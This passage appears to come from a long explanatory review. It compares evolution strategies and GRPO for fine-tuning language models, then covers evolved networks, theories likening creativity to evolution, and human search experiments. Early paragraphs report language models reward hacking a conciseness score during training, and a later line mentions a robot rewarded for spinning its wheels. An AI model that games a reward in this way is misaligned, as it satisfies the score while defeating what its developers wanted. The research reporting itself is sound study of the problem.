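| ES, smaller noise | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, larger noise | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

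The ES earned similar rewards without a penalty and without hacking, and it changed the model's outputs less. Its results also varied less between runs. The paper reports a 15.5-fold difference in spread, which is the ratio of the largest GRPO figure to the smallest ES figure. For the highest-scoring setting of each method, the ratio is about five. Hoy and colleagues also found less variation with the ES on Countdown, where accuracy over three runs was 74.5 ± 0.7% for the ES and 69.2 ± 4.9% for GRPO.

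This is a single test of one model with one scoring rule. If the ES hacked the reward in 31% of runs, eight runs without hacking would still happen about one time in twenty. A moderate penalty also stopped the hacking under GRPO, so developers already have a way to treat the problem, though they have to find the right penalty strength.

The paper's explanation is that an ES optimizes a whole neighbourhood of models, and a model that hacks the reward usually has few neighbours that also score well. If so, an ES discourages only hacks that stop working when the weights change slightly. Suppose a rule rewards short answers and a model replies "yes" to everything. It would probably keep doing so after a small change to its weights, so averaging over neighbours would do little to discourage it.

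The paper also suggests that models trained with an ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, but the conciseness test did not measure guardrails. Keeping them would require training to preserve behaviour that the reward does not measure, and other researchers have found that an ES can damage such behaviour.

### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how an everyday situation is likely to continue. Under the ES, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. The experiment used only one model, one training task and one test of abilities the model already had, as the paper partly acknowledges.

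Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a longer sequence of tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 100 ES steps per task, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. Under GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. They had switched off the KL penalty, so it can't explain GRPO's stability. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

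The paper describes both methods as comparatively stable on tasks learned earlier. But averaged over three runs, the ES's accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% to 64.9% after the three later tasks, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, while GRPO's stayed at about 70%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under the ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. Training for 300 ES steps per task clearly worsened the loss of performance on earlier tasks.

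### Why the weights drift

Both groups also measured how far training had moved the weights. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 steps, ES had moved their model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found ratios between 87 and 107. They attribute the distance to movement in directions that barely affect the score.

The program normalises the scores in each round to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the noise of the 30 versions, weighted by these scores. If a weight has no effect on the score, this average is random noise with a standard deviation of 1/√30. The program multiplies the average by the step size α, so each step moves the weight by about α/√30 in a random direction, and after T steps these moves add up to about α√(T/30). With α = 0.00075 and T = 100, the weight has typically moved by 0.00137.

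A tiny change to every weight becomes a large change overall. The total distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so for d weights and a population of N it is

distance ≈ α√(Td/N)

For four billion weights and a population of 30, this gives the second column below.

| ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
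| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula assumes that no weight affects the score, yet it predicts the measured distance to within 1%, so almost all of the movement was a random walk. The useful part was far too small to show up in the total, but it raised accuracy on Countdown from about 20% to 75%.

The distance evolution moves a model depends on the step size, the number of steps and the population, so it can't be a fixed property of evolution. Abdi and colleagues' longer training explains part of the gap between the ratios of 1,000 and 100. But five times as many steps increases the distance by a factor of only about 2.2, and their model had fewer weights, which reduces the distance. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from differences in how far GRPO moved the two models.

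Two further tests support the idea that most of the movement was irrelevant to the training task. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The mixtures scored about as well as the original models, and sometimes better, but they should have scored much worse than either if the two models were separate peaks on the fitness landscape. The researchers also moved the untrained model in random directions, and its accuracy on other tasks fell in much the same way as it did in the direction ES had taken.

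This also explains how an ES can cause forgetting. The reward keeps the model from moving in directions that would hurt the training task, but it does not protect abilities that the task doesn't use, and a random walk can eventually go far enough to damage them. GRPO's direction was more damaging for a given distance, but GRPO did less harm overall because it moved the model only about a hundredth as far.

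Stopping earlier, using a smaller step size or using a larger population would reduce the drift. According to the formula, quadrupling the population halves the distance for the same number of steps but takes four times the compute. A poster for *Evolution Strategies at Scale* lists overcoming forgetting among the next problems to work on.

### Drift without forgetting

Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics problems and a fourth on harder ones, using the same amount of computation for ES and GRPO. ES moved the models' weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the ES-trained models mostly kept their performance on other tasks.

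To see how much of this movement mattered, the researchers reversed the smallest weight changes and kept the rest. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they could reverse 92% of the changes with little effect on the training task. The remaining 8% still put the model 26 times as far from its starting point as GRPO had, so removing the small changes did not leave an update as small as GRPO's. Many of the largest changes were in normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Hoy and colleagues found that these layers also departed most from a random walk, which suggests that the ES makes some of its useful changes there.

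Ba and colleagues argue that the forgetting in the earlier experiment came from overfitting to a small training set. That is possible, but it does not explain all the results. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 problems per task and saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately, yet general knowledge still fell when they trained on the tasks in sequence. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and length of training, so an experiment that changed only the size of the training set would test the explanation more directly.

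Whether ES or GRPO preserved more ability also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Ba and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solves with one answer and the share it solves with at least one of 32 answers. The table, calculated from their results, gives the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points, over five tasks outside the training set.

| Model | One answer, ES | One answer, GRPO | 32 answers, ES | 32 answers, GRPO |
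|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

GRPO did better with one answer per problem, and the ES did better with 32. This can happen because GRPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving each at least once. If training makes it certain to solve the first and unable to solve the second, its average success rate rises from 10% to 50% with one answer but falls from 97% to 50% with 32.

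Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why an ES keeps more variety. If one version of a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and another has a 60% chance, one answer from each gives a 68% chance of at least one success. Two answers from a single model with the average chance, 40%, give 64%. An ES searches with a varied population like this but ends with a single model, so the proof that the benefit carries over to that model needs extra assumptions about how closely it matches the better members of the population.

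The two methods can also work in sequence. On the harder mathematics problems, half a run of ES followed by half a run of GRPO raised the success rate with one answer per problem from 47.7% to 52.3%, close to the 52.9% from GRPO alone. With 32 answers per problem, the success rate reached 79.2%, slightly higher than with either method alone.

### The same image from two different networks

All these language models had been trained on text by gradient descent before an ES changed them, so most of their internal structure probably came from that training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had evolved from the start. It came from Picbreeder, a website that showed each user 15 images. The user picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them to make the next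 set.

Each Picbreeder network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Researchers can also display each neuron's activity across all the pixels as an image, to see how the network builds the final image step by step.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and converted it into a layered form that does the same computation, because gradient descent had failed to reproduce the image on the original layout. They then gave a second network the same layers but random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

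In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to features of the skull image, such as the eyes or mouth. The gradient-trained network shows irregular patches in most layers and does not become symmetric until the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network changed the width of the mouth or made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the gradient-trained network distorted the image without any recognisable pattern.

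The paper calls the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each side of the face, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. The paper hypothesises that conventional gradient training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such networks, and that this may limit how well large models generalise, create and learn new things.

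This could happen with the skull because the training error measures only whether each pixel has the right colour. The error is the same whether one set of weights draws both eyes or a separate set draws each. A shared set becomes an advantage when the network has to change, because one adjustment then alters both eyes.

The comparison does not show that mutation produces better structure than gradients do, because the two networks differed in several other ways.

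| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| How the weights changed | Random mutation | Gradient descent from random weights |
| What guided the search | People choosing images they found interesting | A numerical error |
| Target | None fixed in advance | The finished skull |
| Architecture | Grew from a smaller network | Fixed at its final size |

A user who sees 15 mutated versions of a face is likely to prefer those that still look like faces. Over many generations, this preference could favour networks in which mutations produce orderly changes. Users also had no fixed target, so they could build on a promising accident, such as a mutation that turned an egg into something like a teapot.

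Growth could produce symmetry more directly. If an early neuron responds equally to points the same distance left and right of centre, any later neuron that takes its input only from that one will be symmetric too. The trained copy started with all its layers and random weights in each, so it had no such early structure to build on.

Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to show the same fault as gradient descent, and suggest that gradient descent used to search for novelty might show much less of it. They repeated the comparison on two other Picbreeder images, and they also found fractured structure in networks with a more standard type of neuron. These checks make it less likely that the skull result was a fluke, but they do not remove the four differences.

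The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each. This fits the idea that the model did not use one shared procedure for addition, though six trials on an old model are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured structure could remain. If so, tests of a model's answers could not rule out that structure, and researchers would have to examine the model's internals.

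A more direct experiment on the skull would be to give an evolution strategy the same layered network, random starting weights and finished image as a target that gradient descent had, so that only the method of changing the weights differed. If the resulting network was also fractured, mutation and selection alone could not explain the orderly structure of the Picbreeder network.

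## Theory and experiments comparing evolution with human thinking

On Picbreeder, a computer varied the images and people selected among them. Some psychologists think that both steps also happen in a single mind. In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people gain new knowledge through blind variation and selective retention, meaning that they produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep the ones that do.

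Others had held similar views before him. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points to Alexander Bain, whose book came out in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. William James said in an 1880 lecture that an unstable brain produces new ideas by accident, and that the outside world then preserves or destroys them (quoted in *Evolution in Mind*, Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, 2017).

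### Where the testing happens

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), ranked living things by how they test their behaviour. A Darwinian creature has a fixed response to its surroundings and dies if that response is bad enough. A Skinnerian creature tries several responses during its life and repeats those that bring a reward, as in the experiments of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. A Popperian creature first tries a response in an inner model of the world and can discard it there. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.

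Suppose the ice on a river is thin. Darwinian creatures that walk onto it drown, and over generations their kind becomes rarer. A Skinnerian creature falls in, climbs out, and avoids ice afterwards. A Popperian creature imagines the ice breaking and walks to the bridge. Campbell's theory can cover all three cases, because each involves trying something and keeping what works. But a failed trial kills the Darwinian creature, whereas the Popperian creature loses only the moment it spent thinking.

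### How blind ideas are

Many critics of the theory objected that people do not generate ideas blindly. A modern chemist who sees a strange reaction doesn't consider phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who studies creativity, compared the theory to a "conventional religious faith".

Simonton, the theory's most active defender, accepts part of the blame for this dispute. In earlier work he treated blind variation as random variation and called the theory Darwinian. Campbell had done neither, and his 1960 article did not cite Darwin. A search can be blind without being random. For example, someone who searches a field strip by strip for a lost ring follows a strict order but does not know which strip contains the ring. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", which is closer to his meaning, but it never caught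 on.

Campbell did not define blindness exactly. Simonton now does so with three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that an idea comes to mind at once is p, its usefulness is u, and v is how well the person knows that usefulness before testing the idea. An idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. Its creativity c and its "sightedness" s are

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

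The values below are mostly Simonton's own examples.

| Idea | p | u | v | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula on a quadratic equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explaining a reaction by phlogiston today | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fairly obvious idea with a fair chance of working | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An original idea backed by a hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
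| A useful discovery made entirely by accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Since 1 − v is one of the factors in c, creativity cannot exceed 1 − v. An idea with a creativity of 0.8 must have a v of 0.2 or less, so highly creative ideas are blind by definition. Simonton concedes that this can make the theory look like a tautology but argues that it still produces testable predictions. The definition cannot establish how much people know about their ideas before they test them.

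It also gives little weight to the chemist who never thinks of phlogiston. Simonton calls this kind of guidance trivial, because an idea that a person rejects as useless is not creative anyway. But it matters a great deal in a comparison with evolution. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible answers, and an expert's knowledge rules out 990 without a test. The remaining ten are equally likely, so v is about 0.1 for each and the expert's trials are nearly blind. Yet cutting 1,000 answers to ten takes 6.6 bits of information, and finding the right one among ten takes only 3.3, so the expert has two-thirds of the necessary information before the first trial. A basic genetic algorithm would have to get all ten bits from its scores.

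One of Simonton's historical cases fits this pattern. James Watson used molecular models to find out how the four bases of DNA pair up inside the double helix. By Simonton's count, Watson had four combinations to try, each with about a one-in-four chance of being right. He chose among them largely blindly, but a great deal of chemistry had already narrowed the problem to those four.

Simonton also tried to test the theory on finished works instead of single thoughts. His "equal-odds rule" predicts that a creator's success rate does not depend on how many works they produce. If a composer with 50 works has five successes, one with 100 should have about ten. Several later studies challenged the rule. Simonton now regards the move from thoughts to works as a distortion of Campbell's theory, so these studies count against his extension more than against the original.

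Gabora (2013) raises a different objection, about selection. She argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next one, so the sketches never competed as members of one generation. Working on one idea at a time doesn't alone rule out an evolutionary process, since the (1+1) EA also has only one parent and one offspring. Changing standards are a bigger difficulty. Selection can still operate under them, as it did on Picbreeder, where users had no fixed target. But most of the mathematical results on evolutionary search assume a fixed scoring rule and wouldn't apply to an artist whose aims develop with the work.

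### Selection and Bayes' rule

The selection part of the schema theorem has the same form as Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should change their beliefs in the light of evidence. Suchow and colleagues use this match to make the comparison between evolution and thought more exact. If variant i makes up a share p_i of a population and has fitness f_i, its share in the next generation is

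new p_i = p_i × f_i / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness. If hypothesis h_i has prior probability P(h_i), its probability after someone observes data d is

P(h_i | d) = P(h_i) × P(d | h_i) / Σ P(h_j) × P(d | h_j)

where the sum covers all the hypotheses. The probability of the data under a hypothesis, called the likelihood, takes the place of fitness. The sum is the average likelihood, which takes the place of average fitness.

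Suppose someone draws a red ball from one of three bags without knowing which bag it came from. The bags contain 10%, 20% and 40% red balls, and the person's prior probabilities for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the ratios of the likelihoods matter, so we can write the likelihoods as 1, 2 and 4.

| Bag or variant | Prior or share | Likelihood or fitness | Product | New probability or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
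| 10% red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| 20% red | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| 40% red | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 |

The products add up to 1.9, and dividing each by 1.9 gives the last column. The person should now think the third bag is the most likely, although it began as the least likely. Three variants with these shares and fitnesses would change in exactly the same way over one generation.

After this, the two processes can give different results. If the person puts the ball back and draws another red one, the probabilities become 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653. If the second ball is not red, the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the probabilities become nearly equal, at 0.319, 0.340 and 0.340. An evolutionary algorithm with a fixed scoring rule multiplies the shares by 1, 2 and 4 in every generation, whether or not it has measured anything new. A person who did this after drawing a single red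 ball would be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

The equation for selection also takes the list of variants as given. If a fourth bag contains 90% red balls but the person's prior for it is zero, its probability stays at zero however many red balls come out, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Selection likewise cannot make a variant more common until mutation or crossover has introduced it into the population. But a person who draws nine red balls out of ten will probably suspect that there is a bag nobody mentioned, and can work out roughly what is in it. Neither Bayes' rule nor the equation for selection explains how people come up with this new hypothesis.

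The equations also leave out chance. A population of ten cannot match the table's shares exactly. If it fills its places by random draws from the last column, the first variant disappears about 5% of the time, whereas exact Bayesian updating would leave it at 0.263. Statisticians use a similar method, the particle filter, when exact updating takes too much computation. It represents beliefs with a limited number of samples and redraws them in proportion to how well they fit each new piece of data.

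### Memories and word puzzles

Suchow and colleagues apply the particle filter to working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a short time. When the items disappear from view, no new data arrive, so all the samples have equal fitness and only chance changes their numbers. If 48 samples represent 12 objects, with four samples each, a given object has about a 1.5% chance of losing all its samples in one random redrawing. With two objects, the risk is practically zero. A model with 48 samples, in which an object becomes inaccessible if it has fewer than a minimum number of samples, fitted the way people forgot between one and 12 objects over several seconds. The fit is consistent with competition between memories, but the researchers adapted the model to the task, and other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

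Their second case is creative search, where they replace the population with a single idea that changes step by step. The test is a word puzzle in which the solver gets three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "falling", "actor" and "dust", the answer is "star". The model starts at one of the three words in a network of associated words and repeatedly picks a neighbouring word as a possible move. It always accepts the move if the new word is closer to the three clues on average, and sometimes accepts it if the word is further away. In a simplified version, the model accepts a move from an average distance of two links to a distance of three with a probability of two-thirds.

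The model's accuracy across puzzles correlated with people's. People's successive guesses depended on one another, as the model's did, and did not seem to close in steadily on the answer. This supports Campbell in one respect, since knowledge of where the answer was did not appear to guide the next guess. But the guesses weren't like random mutations, because they followed links between words that people learn over years of using a language. A blind step along these links is much more likely to reach a useful word than a random choice from the dictionary.

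### Choosing between rewards

The psychologist Jack McDowell has used a genetic algorithm to model simpler behaviour, such as an animal's choice between two levers that deliver food at different rates. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* states the main regularity that such a model has to reproduce:

responses to option A / all responses = rewards from A / all rewards

If an animal gets 30 food pellets from the left lever and 10 from the right, the matching law predicts that it will press the left lever 75% of the time. According to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, researchers have found this pattern in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Most studies also find undermatching, in which the better option gets fewer responses than the law predicts, so the animal in this example might press the left lever 70% of the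 time.

McDowell's model keeps a population of 100 potential behaviours and stores each as a string of bits. One set of strings counts as pressing the left lever, another as pressing the right, and others as doing something else. At each time step, the simulated animal performs one behaviour from the population. If that behaviour earns a reward, similar behaviours become more likely to be parents; otherwise, the program picks parents at random. A hundred pairs of parents produce 100 new behaviours by recombining their bits, and mutation flips a bit in some of them. The cycle then repeats.

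None of the program's rules contains the matching law, but McDowell's Lab reports that the simulated behaviour conforms to all the empirically supported equations of matching theory, with parameter values similar to those typical of live animals. McDowell (2021), in *Empirical Matching, Matching Theory, and an Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, relates the research on choice to clinical problems, including attention deficits and aggressive behaviour.

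The result shows that variation and selection are enough to produce this pattern of choice, but not that brains contain a breeding population of behaviours. *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks* compared the model with neural networks on twelve quantitative findings about behaviour. At first the networks behaved differently from the model, largely because of genetic drift, the random changes in McDowell's population that are unrelated to reward. Giving one network a small extra reward at every time step approximated the effect of drift, and its behaviour then converged with that of the genetic algorithm. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce similar records of choices.

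McDowell's simulated animal is a Skinnerian creature, because it has to perform a behaviour to find out what reward it brings. Matching also does not always bring the most reward. The model may describe habitual choice well but explain little about how a person solves an unfamiliar problem.

### Searching a rugged landscape

Researchers can study problem solving by asking people to search the same kind of fitness landscape that evolutionary algorithms search. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) did this with the NK model in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*. An NK landscape has N components, each with a few possible settings. Each component adds an amount to the score that depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. The computer draws these amounts at random. When K is 0, a searcher can improve each component separately and reach the only peak. As K increases, changing one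 component alters the contributions of more of the others, and the landscape gains local peaks.

After a success, participants searched close to the combination they already had. After failures, they gradually tried combinations that differed from it more. More complex landscapes affected this behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often people succeeded or failed.

This is roughly the reverse of Rechenberg's one-fifth rule, a classic rule for evolution strategies that enlarges mutations when more than a fifth of them succeed and shrinks them when fewer do. The rule suits a smooth slope, where frequent success means the steps could be larger and frequent failure means they are overshooting. On a landscape with many peaks, repeated failure may mean the searcher has reached a local peak, where it is better to search more widely, so the participants' habit made sense for the more rugged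 problems.

But they switched to a wider search too early, before they had exhausted the nearby improvements. Suppose a combination has ten on/off components and only one of the ten single changes would improve it. Someone who tries five of these changes and then gives up misses the improvement half the time. A mutation-only hill climber would eventually find it, because it doesn't stop after a few failures. But it would stay indefinitely on a peak that no single change improves, while a person would leave.

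The NK model also gives people little chance to use much of what they are good at. The computer draws the contributions at random, so there is no theme or principle to discover, and a good combination gives little guidance about very different ones. *Human Search in a Fitness Landscape* (2020) questions the assumption that NK landscapes cover the range of complexity in real problems. The experiment is good evidence about how people react to success and failure, but much weaker evidence about how they search when a problem has a structure they can learn.

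### Predicting untried options

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, studied search on landscapes with such a structure. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, 241 people clicked on tiles to reveal how many points each was worth. One experiment used a row of 30 tiles and allowed five or ten clicks per round. The other two used a grid of 121 tiles and allowed 20 or 40 clicks. Tiles close together tended to have similar values, and in the third experiment the values came from the yields of real crops in different parts of a field.

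Wu and colleagues compared 27 models of how people chose their next tile. The best one for most participants, in all three experiments, had two parts. The first part predicts the value of every tile from the tiles already seen, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that the correlation between two tiles a distance d apart is

exp(−d²/2λ²)

where a larger λ means that similarity extends further. The second part adds β times the uncertainty to each predicted value, and prefers the tile with the highest total. A larger β means more curiosity about unknown tiles.

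If a player on a smooth grid with λ = 2 has found one tile whose value is one standard deviation above average, and we ignore noise, the model gives these values for other tiles, in standard deviations from the average.

| Distance from the known tile | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Total if β = 0.5 | Total if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
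| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Far away | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.5, the player would most likely click the tile next to the good one. With β = 1, the tile two steps away would be slightly more attractive, because it is still promising and its value is less certain. If the known tile had been one standard deviation below average, the predictions would be negative and a distant tile would have the highest total at β = 0.5. A single bad result would lower the predictions for the whole neighbourhood, which doesn't happen in a basic genetic algorithm.

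The alternatives included simple rules that keep no model of the grid. One rule is to choose the same tile or a neighbouring one after a click that equals or beats the best so far, and otherwise to pick any unexplored tile at random. This rule resembles mutation and selection, and it predicted most people's choices less well than the model that generalises. Participants tended to underestimate the similarity between tiles, though this caution sometimes helped.

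The tasks were small, which can make people's low number of clicks look more efficient than it was. Someone who clicked 40 different tiles at random would find the best of 121 tiles in a third of the rounds. Participants also saw four fully revealed example grids before starting, so they had a good idea of how the values would vary. The experimenters built most of the grids to reward the kind of generalisation they were studying. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that this kind of generalisation would give people no advantage on a grid with shuffled values.

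People can also guide their search when they get no reward to generalise from. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, 57 people looked for a goal without any sign that they were getting closer. During the first search, they learned to avoid traps and spent more and more time in a part of the environment where actions had unpredictable results. The Avida populations that earned nothing for simpler functions had no comparable way to learn from their failures. But an attraction to unpredictable places can waste time, just as novelty search wasted evaluations when the maze had no outer walls.

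### Trials, transfer and explanation

Trial counts from these experiments are hard to compare directly with those from computer evolution. People clicked at most 40 times per round, far fewer than the trials in the Royal Road and Avida experiments, but those problems were much larger than a grid of 121 tiles. The human participants had also already spent years learning about space, similarity and patterns. A fair comparison would give people and evolutionary programs the same problem and count prior experience as well as trials.

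That earlier experience is useful because people can transfer it. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, the same participants searched for rewards in two tasks, one where nearby places gave similar rewards and one where similar-looking stripe patterns did. A model that generalised by similarity best predicted people's choices in both tasks, and the estimated extent of generalisation was about the same.

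In an earlier experiment with pictures of plants, people who had first practised searching by position did better when the number of leaves and berries predicted the reward, but practice with the plants did not improve searching by position. In the plant task, the model that generalised did no better than one that learned about each option separately. People seem to apply what they know about space to less familiar material, but not equally well in every case.

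A standard genetic algorithm starts each problem with a new random population. An engineer can instead start it with good genomes from an earlier problem, but this helps only if the two problems share an encoding and have good solutions in similar places. Evolution can also transfer experience indirectly, by producing agents that can learn.

In the experiment with striped patterns, people could estimate the value of options they had not tried and rate their confidence in those estimates. A list of scored genomes contains no such estimates until somebody fits a model to it. Still, people can predict values without being able to explain the pattern behind them. A player may sense that good tiles come in clusters without knowing why, and in a computer-generated grid the clustering has no deeper reason.

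Simonton describes a chemist who discovers that a common catalyst works in a new reaction but does not know why. The chemist should look for the reason, because the result might be a fluke that holds only under unusual conditions. An evolutionary algorithm has no step for finding the reason. It keeps the catalyst if the score is high, and any dependence on special conditions will show up only if the tests vary those conditions.

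### Crossing a valley

The Avida lineages that crossed a valley did so by luck, when a useful mutation happened to follow a harmful one. Similarly, the participants who left a combination after repeated failures sometimes had to take a low score before finding anything better, without knowing whether it would lead to a better one. The model of word puzzles also accepts some steps away from the clues. Someone with a map can accept an immediate loss because they can predict the later gain. In the harder robot maze, a driver who saw the whole route would move away from the exit at once, knowing that the route later turns back towards it.

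These experiments give more evidence that people cross valleys by trial and error than by planning. Neither the NK task nor the tile game required participants to predict a sequence of moves in which the early ones look bad. People can clearly plan such sequences in familiar activities, as when a chess player sacrifices a piece. How far ahead they can plan on an unfamiliar problem depends on how quickly they can learn a model of it.

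### Selective and predictive optimisation

These cases differ mainly in where a searcher's information about an option comes from. Selective optimisation, such as mutation and selection, produces candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones. Predictive optimisation uses a model to estimate how options would turn out and chooses one based on those estimates, as a driver does when planning a route on a map.

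Selection and prediction often work together. A Popperian creature may imagine several actions and keep the one with the best imagined result, which is selection among predictions. A player in the tile game predicts the value of every tile, clicks one, and uses the result to improve the next prediction. Engineers also combine the two by training a model on the scores of earlier candidates, then testing only the offspring that the model rates highly.

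Gradient descent fits neither category neatly, because it tries no competing variants and its prediction holds only close to the current parameters. In the earlier example with one parameter, the first step would have reduced the error by 12.8 if the slope had stayed the same. The actual reduction was 10.24, because the slope became gentler along the way. Gradient descent recalculates the slope after each step, so it doesn't need to predict the error at distant settings. Without such predictions, it can't cross a valley on the basis of what is on the other side.

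Selective and predictive methods both tend to choose an option that looks better than it is. If ten options have equal value and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, whether the estimates are predictions or noisy test scores. Repeating the tests reduces this error.

Repeating a test does not help when the test measures the wrong thing. Someone who plans with a faulty model may discover the fault by acting on the plan, as when a driver following an old map reaches a demolished bridge. An evolutionary algorithm has no other information against which to check its fitness function. If that function rewards a robot for spinning its wheels, further testing only confirms that spinning earns a high score.

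## Experiments that evolve agents able to learn

Most of the candidates described so far were complete before the computer scored them. An animal, by contrast, keeps learning after birth, and what it learns affects how many offspring it leaves. Researchers have built small simulations in which evolution produces agents that then learn, to study how evolution and learning affect each other.

### Twenty switches with one correct setting

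Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism with 20 possible connections in its brain. The brain helps the organism only if all 20 are right, which is true of just one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) arrangements. Each connection has its own gene. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a question mark leaves it as a switch for the organism to set during its life.

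An organism in this model learns only by trying random settings of its switches, and it stops when it finds the right one or after 1,000 trials. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the other details. Fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials left when the organism succeeds, so it ranges from 1 for failure to about 20 for immediate success. The population has 1,000 organisms, there is no mutation, and the average genome starts with ten question marks, five 1s and five 0s. Offspring inherit the question marks but not the settings their parents found.

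Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike, as in the runtime proofs with one high-scoring string. With learning, a genome that has Q question marks and no 0s succeeds on each trial with probability 2^−Q. Counting a failed life as 1,000 trials, the expected number of trials is

E = 2^Q × [1 − (1 − 2^−Q)^1000]

and the expected fitness is 20 − 19E/1000.

| Question marks (no wrong genes) | Chance of success in a lifetime | Expected fitness |
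|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3.0% | 1.29 |
| 12 | 21.7% | 3.14 |
| 10 | 62.4% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 98.0% | 15.23 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.39 |
| 0 | 100% | 19.98 |

Each question mark that becomes a 1 halves the number of settings the organism has to search, so a slope now leads up to the spike. In Avida, the experimenters created a slope by rewarding simpler functions. Here only the complete solution is rewarded, but learning makes a partly correct genome valuable because the organism can learn the remaining settings. The slope doesn't extend to genomes with a 0, since a single wrong gene makes success impossible.

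At the start, about three genomes in 1,000 have no 0s. Belew estimates that two of the first 1,000 organisms will succeed, and reports that his simulations agreed. His formula assumes ten question marks per organism, but genomes without 0s have about 13 on average, and correcting for this lowers his estimate from two to about 0.6. With either estimate, the first success should come within a few generations. Random genomes without question marks would need about 1,000 generations of the same size to produce one.

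Successful organisms stay rare at first because crossover with an unsuccessful partner usually brings back some 0s. Belew found that successful organisms spread quickly once two of them mate. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s have disappeared by about the 20th generation.

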